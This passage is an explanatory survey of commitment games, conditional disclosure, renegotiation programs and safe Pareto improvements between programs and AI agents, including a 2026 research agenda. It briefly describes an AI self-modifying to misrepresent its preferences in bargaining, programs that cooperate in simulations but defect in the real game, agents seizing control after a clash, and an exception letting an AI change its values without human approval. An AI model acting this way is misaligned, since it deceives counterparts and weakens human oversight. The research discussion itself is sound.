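M could also use information about the players' preferences. The three resolutions can be placed in a line from Alice's favourite to Bob's. If M can rely on each player liking a resolution less the further it is from their favourite, it can collect the two reported favourites, add (5, 5) as a third vote, and select the middle vote. Neither player can gain by lying, and the result here is (5, 5). But the choice of third vote largely determines the result, so the players may fight over that choice instead.

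### Letting the first committer choose

All three resolutions are efficient, so Sondej's rule of priority by time would settle the example without any formula. If Alice committed first, M gives her the resolution that she ranks highest. She has no reason to lie, since a false report could only get her a worse one. Bob can't stop her by misreporting either. As long as she strictly prefers (11, −1), any other resolution would be worse for her, so (11, −1) remains efficient whatever Bob reports.

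The rule encourages honest reports because it makes the first committer a dictator. Committing first is worth 12 to either player, the difference between 11 and −1, so the rule restores the incentive to race that the waiting period was meant to reduce. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, find a similar advantage in a model of smart contracts, where a game with a single contract is equivalent to one in which a leader commits openly and the others respond.

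M could soften the rule by barring resolutions that give the later committer a payoff below 0. But it would then have to rely on Bob to report his payoff from each resolution, and he would claim that (11, −1) and (5, 5) both give him less than 0.

Drawing lots for who chooses would remove the incentive to lie without rewarding speed. In this example neither player loses by it on average, because a fair draw between (11, −1) and (−1, 11) is worth 5 to each. The draw does worse when there is a good compromise. If the middle resolution gave each player 8, the draw would still be worth only 5 to each. Lotteries allow few other strategy-proof rules. Gibbard showed in 1977 that any strategy-proof rule that uses lotteries must be a mixture of rules that depend on only one player's report and rules that only ever choose between two outcomes.

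### What private preferences add

Strategy-proofness requires honesty to be best against every possible report. Players who are unsure of each other's preferences might still be honest if honesty were best only on average. They might also use payments, which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) proved that even these two changes aren't always enough.

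In the earlier buyout example, Alice has the right to dare. Giving it up would cost her $c$ and gain Bob $v$. Each knows only their own number, and each number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The deal is worth making whenever $v$ is greater than $c$.

M could ask for both numbers and, if $v>c$, charge Bob the $c$ that Alice reported and pay Alice the $v$ that Bob reported. Neither player's report affects their own price, so both can safely tell the truth. But M pays $v$ and collects only $c$, so it loses $v-c$, the whole gain from the deal. This loss averages 1/6 per pair of players, including pairs who make no deal.

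When the ranges of the two numbers overlap, neither side can be sure a deal is worth making. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in this case no rule can complete every worthwhile deal while also making honesty each player's best choice on average, leaving neither player expecting to lose by taking part, and needing no outside money. In this example, the best rule that needs no outside money completes a deal only if $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4. Under this rule, the players get on average 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84%.

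That loss is modest, and it disappears if everyone knows that Bob's gain exceeds Alice's cost, because a price fixed between the two ranges then works without any reports. But players in a commitment race know little about each other, and a failed deal may mean a crash, so the missing 16% could matter more than the rest.

### Proving instead of reporting

Both theorems assume that players can claim anything. In game theory, a player's private information is called their type, and it can include their preferences, their costs or the strength of their army. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, determined what players can achieve with conditional commitments when they have private information but can't prove it. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet three conditions:

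- Feasibility: some plan of action, possibly with joint randomisation, produces the payoffs.
- Interim individual rationality: each player, knowing only their own type, expects at least as much as the others could hold them to.
- Incentive compatibility: no player would gain by passing for another type.

The third condition brings back the problem of false reports. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) remove this problem by letting players prove their types, so a player can withhold information but can't forge it.

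Players who can prove their claims may do so without conditions. For example, a country with a strong army would show it to get a better settlement, and its rival would assume that any country that refused inspection was weak. Economists call this process unravelling, and it can fail when the evidence also exposes something harmful. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a related risk. It finds that when the receiver would use full information to take all the gains, a sender who can disclose evidence does worse in some equilibria than one who can't.

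DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example is a dispute over territory, given here with illustrative numbers. The territory is worth 100, and war lowers each country's payoff by 10. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that country 2's army is strong. If country 1 offers 30, only a weak country 2 accepts, while either type accepts 60. Country 1 does better on average by offering 30 when the chance of a strong army is below 60%, as it is here. A strong country 2 refuses that offer and fights, which gives it 60 on average and leaves country 1 with 20.

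Inspectors could confirm that country 2's army is strong, but they would also discover a weak point. Country 1 would then offer 60 and launch a sneak attack that lowers country 2's payoff by, say, 15. Country 2 would end up with 45, so it prefers to refuse inspection and fight.

Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to attack the weak point and to offer 65 if the army is strong and 30 if it is weak. If the army is strong, country 2 gets 65 instead of 60 and country 1 gets 35 instead of 20. If the army is weak, nothing changes. Forges's players couldn't sustain this deal, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 65.

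### How conditional disclosure works

Each player submits a device that decides both what to disclose and how to act:

```
for each other player j:
    if j's device is the agreed one: show j my private information
if every device is the agreed one: play my part of the agreed plan
else: play my part in punishing the deviator
```

The rule "I disclose if you disclose" would be circular. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by making both decisions depend on which devices the others submitted, as Kalai and colleagues did for actions. If one player submits a different device, the others still disclose their information to one another but not to the deviator. They need this information to coordinate the punishment, which may work only if the deviator remains uncertain.

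The punishment has to work without knowledge of the deviator's type. If $x_j(t_j)$ is what player $j$ expects from the agreement as type $t_j$, there must be one joint punishment $\tau_{-j}$ by the others such that

$$x_j(t_j)\;\ge\;\max_{a_j}\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_j\big(t,(a_j,\tau_{-j})\big)\big]\quad\text{for every type }t_j,$$

where the average is over the other players' types. No type then gains by submitting a different device. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, so the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the ones that meet Forges's first two conditions. They include every efficient outcome that gives each type enough to keep it from deviating.

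Peters and Szentes's contracts can also disclose their owners' information and punish anyone who doesn't disclose theirs. But the disclosure is unconditional, so a deviator can exploit the punisher, and the contracts sustain fewer outcomes.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that players can prove their exact types, make binding commitments after learning them, and share a trustworthy source of randomness. Players must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that a weaker technology is sometimes enough. If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it would do so unconditionally, and the countries could avoid war.

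Requiring devices to match exactly is brittle in the same way as CliqueBot, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a version that simulates the other programs. It extends εGroundedFairBot with separate calls for disclosure and for action. A program needs everyone's type to play the agreed plan, so all the copies have to stop simulating at the same moment, which they coordinate using a shared random signal. The programs have no access to their depth in the chain of simulations, since a program with that information could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game. The program discloses its information with a small probability even to a deviator, so a player can gain slightly by deviating and the equilibrium is only approximate.

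For Alice and Bob, conditional disclosure would expose the false report of 11, −10 and −19, but it wouldn't select (5, 5). Both players prefer all three resolutions to failure, so each resolution has an equilibrium that supports it, with failure as the punishment for deviating. Honest players still have to agree on a device, and each prefers the one that favours them.

### Can anyone read preferences from code?

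Proving a preference is harder than letting inspectors count tanks. Rice's theorem, from computability theory, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) points out that a smart contract that pressures someone into deploying a particular contract can avoid this problem by checking for that exact text. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices can verify a commitment in the same way, but comparing text would confirm only which program Bob submitted, not what he wants.

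Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking a program written to be easy to check. M could require every program to keep its payoffs in a labelled table and choose its actions from that table. Alice would then submit a program whose table lists 11, −10 and −19. Every inspection would correctly confirm that the program has these preferences, even though Alice doesn't. Verification achieves little when the program is only a delegate, because its author can give it goals that misrepresent her own.

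An AI system acting on its own behalf would have no author to conceal. But if it could modify itself, it might make itself truly dislike (5, 5) before negotiations began. It would have to do this before the others settled their preferences or policies, which is another commitment race.

Observing a program's choices isn't enough either. Alice's true and false reports rank the three resolutions in the same order and differ only in how strong the preferences are. To tell the reports apart, M could offer her a choice between (5, 5) for certain and a gamble between (11, −1) and failure. With her true payoffs, she takes the gamble only if its probability of success is above 25/31, or about 81%. With the false ones, she would take it if that probability were above 10/31, or about 32%. The test works only if she can't tell that it is a test, since otherwise she would answer as the false report requires.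 Renegotiation programs need less information, because they report which outcomes they would accept and not how strongly they prefer them.

DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a neural network without cleanly separated modules may have to share all its parameters to prove anything about itself, which could reveal weaknesses along with preferences. Conditional disclosure would make this safer, but the recipient would still need a way to find the preferences in the parameters.

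## Renegotiation between programs whose demands clash

The protocols described so far are meant to keep commitments from clashing or to settle which one gives way. Another approach leaves both demands in place and makes the clash less damaging. In the territorial dispute from the last section, a strong country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would reduce each country's payoff by 10. If the countries drew lots for the territory with the same odds instead, country 2 would average 70 instead of 60, and country 1 would average 30 instead of 20. They wouldn't have to agree on a fair division, because the lottery would use the odds of the war they would otherwise have fought.

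An agreement between players to draw lots whenever they would have fought is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). An SPI is a change to the players' strategies that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever the original strategies were, and makes someone better off in some cases.

### Delegates who play a modified game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for players who send representatives to play on their behalf. Each player trusts its representative's judgement but can't assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. But the players can jointly tell them to use only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently from the players themselves.

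*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* opens with a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, where geologists have found oil. Both want to annex it, and both fear the war that would follow if neither backed down. In a version with illustrative numbers, each country's delegate can demand the desert or hold back. If only one delegate demands it, that delegate's country gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each country gets 2. If both demand it, they go to war and each gets −10.

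Suppose the countries agree to keep their armies out of it, so that two demands lead to a lawsuit worth −1 to each. Delegates who know this will make bolder demands, because demanding is now better than holding back whenever the other side demands with a probability below 2/3, up from 1/6 with armies. If the delegates play the randomised equilibrium, each country's average payoff falls from 1.67 to 0.67, so making conflict less damaging has alone left both countries worse off.

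The remedy is to tell the delegates to treat the lawsuit as if it were worth −10. They then face the same game as before and should play it the same way, but each country now loses 1 instead of 10 if they clash. In the randomised equilibrium, each country averages 1.92. The countries don't need to know that the delegates would play that equilibrium, because the change helps after a clash and makes no difference otherwise.

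Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives ignore strictly dominated strategies and play games with the same structure in the same way. The same reasoning can help an outsider choose which game other people will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing between Chicken and a trivial game that pays Alice and Bob $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken. But if one game is an SPI on another, the outsider can choose it without knowing how the players would play either.

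A surrogate goal applies the idea to an agent that expects threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. The agent adopts an extra goal that matters to nobody else, such as that a particular blank sheet of paper should never burn. It gives in to threats against the sheet as often as it would to equally credible threats against the things it already valued. If burning the sheet is slightly easier for the threatener, the threatener will choose that threat, and carrying it out destroys only the sheet. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls the extra goal a "honeypot". The agent has to match its old rate of giving in quite closely, because threateners return to the original threats if it gives in less often, and it attracts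 new threats if it gives in more often.

### The renegotiation program, line by line

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply SPIs to the program game, where players have beliefs about each other's programs and maximise expected payoff. Their renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and a rule that replaces some outcomes with better ones.

```
1  if the other program is also a renegotiation program:
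2      outcome = what our two defaults do against each other
3      if both our rules replace this outcome with the same one:
4          play my part of the replacement
5      else:
6          play my part of the original outcome
7  else:
8      play what my default plays against the other program
```

Line 1 checks that the other program follows the same template. The defaults and rules inside the two programs can differ, so the players don't have to agree on a complete text as users of CliqueBot do. Line 2 runs only the defaults, which are not renegotiation programs, so the programs don't run each other in an endless chain. Line 3 compares the replacements that the two rules propose. A rule may never propose an outcome worse for either player than the original.

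Suppose the defaults in the Scheduling Game are "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2", which gave both people 0 earlier. If both rules replace every missed meeting with a meeting at Slot 3, line 4 sends both assistants to Slot 3 and each person gets 1. If Column's default had been to yield, line 2 would have found a meeting at Slot 1, and the rules would not have changed it. Row's demand is therefore as likely to succeed as before.

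The replacement doesn't have to be a good outcome. In an example from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share whatever happens, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but after a clash both agents try to seize control without using the device.

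### Why a player would submit one

Suppose Row has chosen a program and is considering putting it inside a renegotiation program. If Column's program doesn't renegotiate, or if it does but its rule proposes a different replacement, Row's program plays its default, as it would have done anyway. If the two rules agree, Row gets at least as much as the defaults would have produced. Row therefore can't lose by renegotiating, whichever program Column submits, so Row's beliefs about Column don't matter. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players choose to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff.

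This argument depends on Column's program not reacting to the renegotiation program itself. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain of this. When two programs fail to renegotiate, each must respond to the other exactly as it would respond to the other's default program.

Column's cautious program from the Scheduling Game breaks this assumption by accident. It plays Slot 2 unless it reads the exact text "always Slot 1". If Row puts that text inside a renegotiation program, the texts no longer match, so Column's program plays Slot 2. Row then gets 0 instead of 3, and Column gets 0 instead of 1. Column therefore has a good reason to make the program check the default inside a renegotiation program.

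Column might also deliberately punish renegotiation by demanding more from any program that seems built to avoid a clash. DiGiovanni answers that Row can reserve the better outcome for programs that don't do this. An opponent that demanded more would then lose the offer that made the higher demand safe. He acknowledges that agents may avoid studying each other closely, because studying others makes an agent easier to exploit, and may react only to whether the other side uses SPIs at all. An agent that refuses to renegotiate with anyone could then bargain harder against everyone who does.

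### Accepting a set of outcomes

The players still have to propose the same replacement. If Row's rule turns a missed meeting into a meeting at Slot 1 and Column's rule turns it into one at Slot 2, line 3 fails and both get 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem, and it looks a lot like the bargaining problem that renegotiation was meant to solve.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it with conditional set-valued renegotiation. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the default. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome that no other outcome in the overlap improves on. If they don't overlap, the programs play their defaults. The players can use joint lotteries, so the possible payoffs in the Scheduling Game fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3).

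Row can announce a set containing (3, 1) and every outcome that is no better than (3, 1) for either player. Column can do the same with (1, 3). The two sets then overlap in the outcomes that give each player at most 1, and the selection rule picks (1, 1). If Column also accepts (3, 1), Row gets 3 instead. Announcing a set therefore lets Row accept a small improvement without giving up the chance of a large one.

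Each set can also depend on how the other program forms its own set. Suppose Row accepts only a lottery worth (2, 0.8) and could add (1, 1). If Column accepts only (1, 1), adding it raises Row's payoff from 0 to 1. But if Column accepts both outcomes, the selection rule might pick (1, 1), and Row would get 1 instead of 2. A conditional set can include (1, 1) in the first case and leave it out in the second.

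The players need to use the same selection rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one. Any outcome they could reach under one rule is also available under another, because they can narrow their sets until only that outcome is in the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare this to agreeing on a programming language.

### The Pareto meet minimum

With these programs, each player can secure at least the worst payoff that they get in any efficient outcome. If $E$ is the set of efficient outcomes, this payoff is

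$$m_i=\min_{a\in E}u_i(a).$$

These payoffs, one for each player, make up the Pareto meet minimum. They are the same payoffs as in Rabin's result about talks before bargaining, but here the players don't have to know each other's strategies.

| | Efficient outcomes | Pareto meet minimum | Payoffs after a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scheduling Game** | (3, 1), (1, 3) and lotteries between them | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
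| **Chicken** | (10, −20), (−20, 10) and lotteries between them | −20, −20 | −100, −100 |

In both games, a player would get this by giving in completely. In Chicken, the guarantee therefore helps only a driver who dares. She keeps her chance of winning 10, and if the other driver dares too, she loses no more than she would have by swerving.

To see why the players reach these payoffs, suppose Row's program and some program of Column's would end in a missed meeting. Row now adds to its set every outcome that gives Column exactly 1 and Row between 1 and 3. None of these is better for Column than giving in, so Column has no reason to withdraw an outcome it would otherwise have accepted. DiGiovanni and colleagues state this as an assumption. At most, Column responds by accepting some of the added outcomes.

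If Column accepts none of them, the result doesn't change. If Column accepts some, the overlap gains only outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the missed meeting. When the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the previous choice, the selection rule's new choice must also be at least as good for both. Row therefore can't lose by adding these outcomes. By the same argument, Column can safely add every outcome that gives Row exactly 1 and Column between 1 and 3. Both additions include (1, 1), so the programs always find an agreement, and neither player gets less than 1.

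### Why the players may get no more

A fair coin toss between Slot 1 and Slot 2 is worth 2 to each player, but they may not both accept it. Suppose Row believes that Column will accept (3, 1) with probability $b$ as long as Row offers nothing better. If Row holds out for (3, 1), it gets 3 if Column accepts and 1 otherwise, an average of $1+2b$. If Row also accepts the coin toss, Column has a reason to remove (3, 1) from its own set, and Row gets 2. So Row does better by holding out when $b$ is above 1/2. If both players are that optimistic, both hold out and each gets 1.

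More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate repeatedly, with each round starting from the result of the last and improving both players' payoffs. Each player may believe that the other will concede almost everything in the final round, and therefore offer as little as possible until then. If each concedes 0.01 per round, ten rounds raise the payoffs only from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in any bargaining problem of this kind, for any number of rounds, some beliefs leave the players arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum.

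### Does a cheaper clash raise demands?

The guarantee is relative to playing the same defaults without renegotiation. But players may choose bolder defaults because they expect to renegotiate, much as insured drivers may take more risks.

In the Scheduling Game without renegotiation, demanding Slot 1 beats yielding only if Column yields with a probability above 1/3. If renegotiation turns a clash into (1, 1), demanding Slot 1 is never worse than yielding and is better whenever there is any chance that Column yields. Both players then make their demands and get 1 each. Without renegotiation, one of them might have yielded, for a total of 4 instead of 2. In Chicken, daring becomes as safe as swerving. The floor still holds, but players can end up at it far more often than they would have clashed without renegotiation.

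DiGiovanni reports a weakness in the paper's second algorithm, which uses sets. Because the algorithm offers the Pareto meet minimum to any program of the same type, an opponent risks little by bargaining more aggressively. He expects making the offer conditional to solve this, but has not yet confirmed it formally. He also describes two conditions that players might impose on each other before they take part.

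Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other agent hadn't taken part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had *known in advance* that the other agent wouldn't take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the opponent wouldn't. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

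In the program game, participation independence holds automatically, because the players choose their defaults separately and a renegotiation program doesn't change its default's demand. An opponent therefore gains nothing by refusing to take part. DiGiovanni is less sure of the exact argument for foreknowledge independence, but the condition would prevent one clear harm, since the agent that raised its demand to 60% is more likely to end up in a real conflict with anyone who doesn't use SPIs. Foreknowledge independence is also harder to verify, because a program's text shows what it will demand but not what its author would have written under different expectations.

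Surrogate goals may meet this condition if the agent adopts them early enough. An agent that already cares about the surrogate loses something when a threat against the surrogate is carried out, so it has no reason to raise its demands. But if it sets its demands first, knowing that threats will later target a surrogate instead, it can make reckless demands because it has less to lose.

### Better than what?

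Oesterheld has raised a related objection, which DiGiovanni calls the justification gap, to his own proposal. An SPI in the original sense is better than telling the delegates to play the true game, but not necessarily better than every other instruction the players could give.

In the desert example, Aliceland could tell its delegate that a lawsuit is harmless, so that the delegate always demands the desert. If Bobbesia's delegate knows this and treats a lawsuit as worth −10, it will hold back, and Aliceland will get 4. Once the countries can give their delegates false payoffs, each may prefer to use those payoffs aggressively. The SPI looks attractive only if both sides accept honest instructions as the alternative.

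DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by defining improvement relative to any program a player might have chosen, including an aggressive one, so their model gives no default special status. But players still choose which program to improve, and the possibility of renegotiation can affect that choice.

### When one side moves first

The proofs also assume that the players choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the main argument still holds without this assumption, but that this result needs more careful checking.

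The Scheduling Game shows why it might not. Suppose Row publishes a renegotiation program that demands Slot 1 and accepts (1, 1) after a clash. Column reads it and can get 1 either by yielding or by clashing and renegotiating. Column therefore has no incentive to yield, and Row may get 1 instead of 3. If Row had published only "always Slot 1", Column would have yielded, because a clash would have given it 0. A first mover who is confident that the other side will read the program therefore has a reason not to renegotiate. Row could instead offer Column a little less than the payoff from yielding, say 0.9. Column would then still prefer to yield, and an accidental clash would be much less harmful than it would be without renegotiation.

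DiGiovanni and colleagues also mention that a first mover with private information could reveal some of it by deciding to renegotiate. A country that offers to avoid a war, for example, may look as if it expects to lose.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Renegotiation programs have to be readable to each other, because each must recognise the other's template, run the other's default, and work out how the other would have treated a program that doesn't renegotiate. DiGiovanni asks whether an AI system with a surrogate goal could be less transparent, since others would only have to verify the change to its goals. People and governments can't prove even a change like that in their own decision-making.

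Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study commitments that others can verify after the game from the players' actions. Courts or the fear of losing reputation can enforce such promises. In the main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, and can assert its claim with its navy or by announcement. Claiming all of it is always worse for a country than announcing a claim to the disputed part, so by default both claim only the disputed part.

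Before acting, the countries can play a *token game*. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The words have no effect of their own, but the countries have promised beforehand what they will do for every pair of words.

| Answers | Payoffs by default | Payoffs with the token game | What the countries do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | a lottery over three peaceful outcomes |
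| One "navy", one "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | a lottery between (8, −1) and (−1, 8), with odds of 2 to 1 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | an even lottery between (2, 2) and war |

The outcomes worth (8, −1) and (−1, 8) occur when both countries claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy. Neither country would risk this without an agreement, but it has the highest total payoff in the game. Every payoff $v$ in the original game becomes $0.6v+2$ in the token game, so the two games have the same structure, and the countries should give the answers that match what they would have done anyway. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last outcome, but their formula gives −4.)

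A clash in the token game has to stay bad for both countries, because otherwise they would answer "navy" more often. If both answer "navy", they still go to war half the time. Both would then rather break the promise, so someone else has to enforce it.

This method doesn't help in Chicken or the Scheduling Game. It can only change a player's payoff $v$ to $mv+b$, with the same $b$ and positive $m$ for all of that player's payoffs. An efficient outcome has to keep its payoffs, since nobody can gain there without someone else losing. Both games have two efficient outcomes that players might reach by default, and each player's payoff differs between them. A straight line that leaves two different values unchanged leaves every value unchanged, so the method can't improve any payoff.

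Sauerberg and Oesterheld also determined how hard such improvements are to compute. In the next table, "fast" means in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. NP-hard problems have no known fast method.

| Type of promise | Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Not to use certain actions | Find out whether any such promise is an SPI | NP-complete |
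| Not to use certain actions | Check one given promise | as hard as graph isomorphism |
| Token game with joint lotteries | Find out whether an SPI exists | fast |
| Token game without lotteries | Find out whether an SPI exists | fast for any fixed number of players |
| One player remaps its default action | Find out whether an SPI exists | NP-hard |
| All players remap their default actions | Find out whether an SPI exists | fast |

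An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same except for their labels. Computer scientists believe it is harder than the problems a computer can solve quickly but easier than NP-complete problems. These results concern the worst case in large games and are no obstacle in a game with four actions per player.

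In the last two rows, players must credibly reveal what they would have done by default. A player can do this if, for instance, they have publicly decided to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. If all players can do this, an SPI exists whenever some outcome that survives the removal of dominated actions is inefficient. One such outcome is the crash in Chicken, which the drivers can replace with two swerves, as renegotiation programs would. Token games require less disclosure but can't make this replacement.

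### Selling the cost of a clash

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments to token games. Payments between the players make more safe Pareto improvements possible, though still none in the Chicken game used here. In that game, a player can achieve one by selling a claim to an outside investor.

The drivers first play a token version of Chicken on paper. Whatever they write, one of them then really dares and the other swerves, for a total of −10. They pay each other until each has the payoff that their written answers would have produced in the original game, and the money left over goes to the investor. This is 0 if the answers have one driver winning, 30 if both wrote "swerve" and 190 if both wrote "dare". An investor who expects the randomised equilibrium would pay

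$$\frac{64}{121}\cdot 30+\frac{9}{121}\cdot 190=30$$

for this claim. The drivers split the price, so each averages −5 instead of −20. Two dares still cost each driver 100, now in money, and the sale price doesn't depend on what either writes. Neither has a new reason to dare, so this scheme avoids the increase in demands that a cheap clash can cause.

The scheme assumes that drivers can pay such sums and that money is worth the same to everyone. It also requires that the investor can't influence the drivers and that the drivers can't make other commitments before the sale, since they could use those to raise the price by making a crash more likely.

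Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments produced SPIs far more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger. Choosing among the SPIs also tended to be a harder bargaining problem, because payments let the players divide the gains in many more ways.

### The 2026 agenda and its tests of AI models

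The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London that works on worst-case risks from advanced AI, posted DiGiovanni's agenda on 20 April 2026. DiGiovanni expects that capable AI systems will probably use SPIs without any help, but he worries that they or their developers could rule SPIs out by mistake, for example by making crude commitments too early.

One of his examples is a rule that an AI system may never change its values without human approval. The rule is sensible, but it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult any human. He thinks the exception would add very little risk. That seems optimistic, since the system itself would have to judge whether the change is a surrogate goal and whether it can consult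 any human.

The Center plans to test whether current models make such mistakes. It would check whether they recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, overlook an SPI where one is clearly advisable, or misjudge whether a proposal is an SPI. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. The researchers also want to see whether reading material about SPIs improves a model's behaviour.

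DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, although they help with some tasks. The agenda gives no scores for any model. He also warns that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that results from today's models may not apply to later ones.
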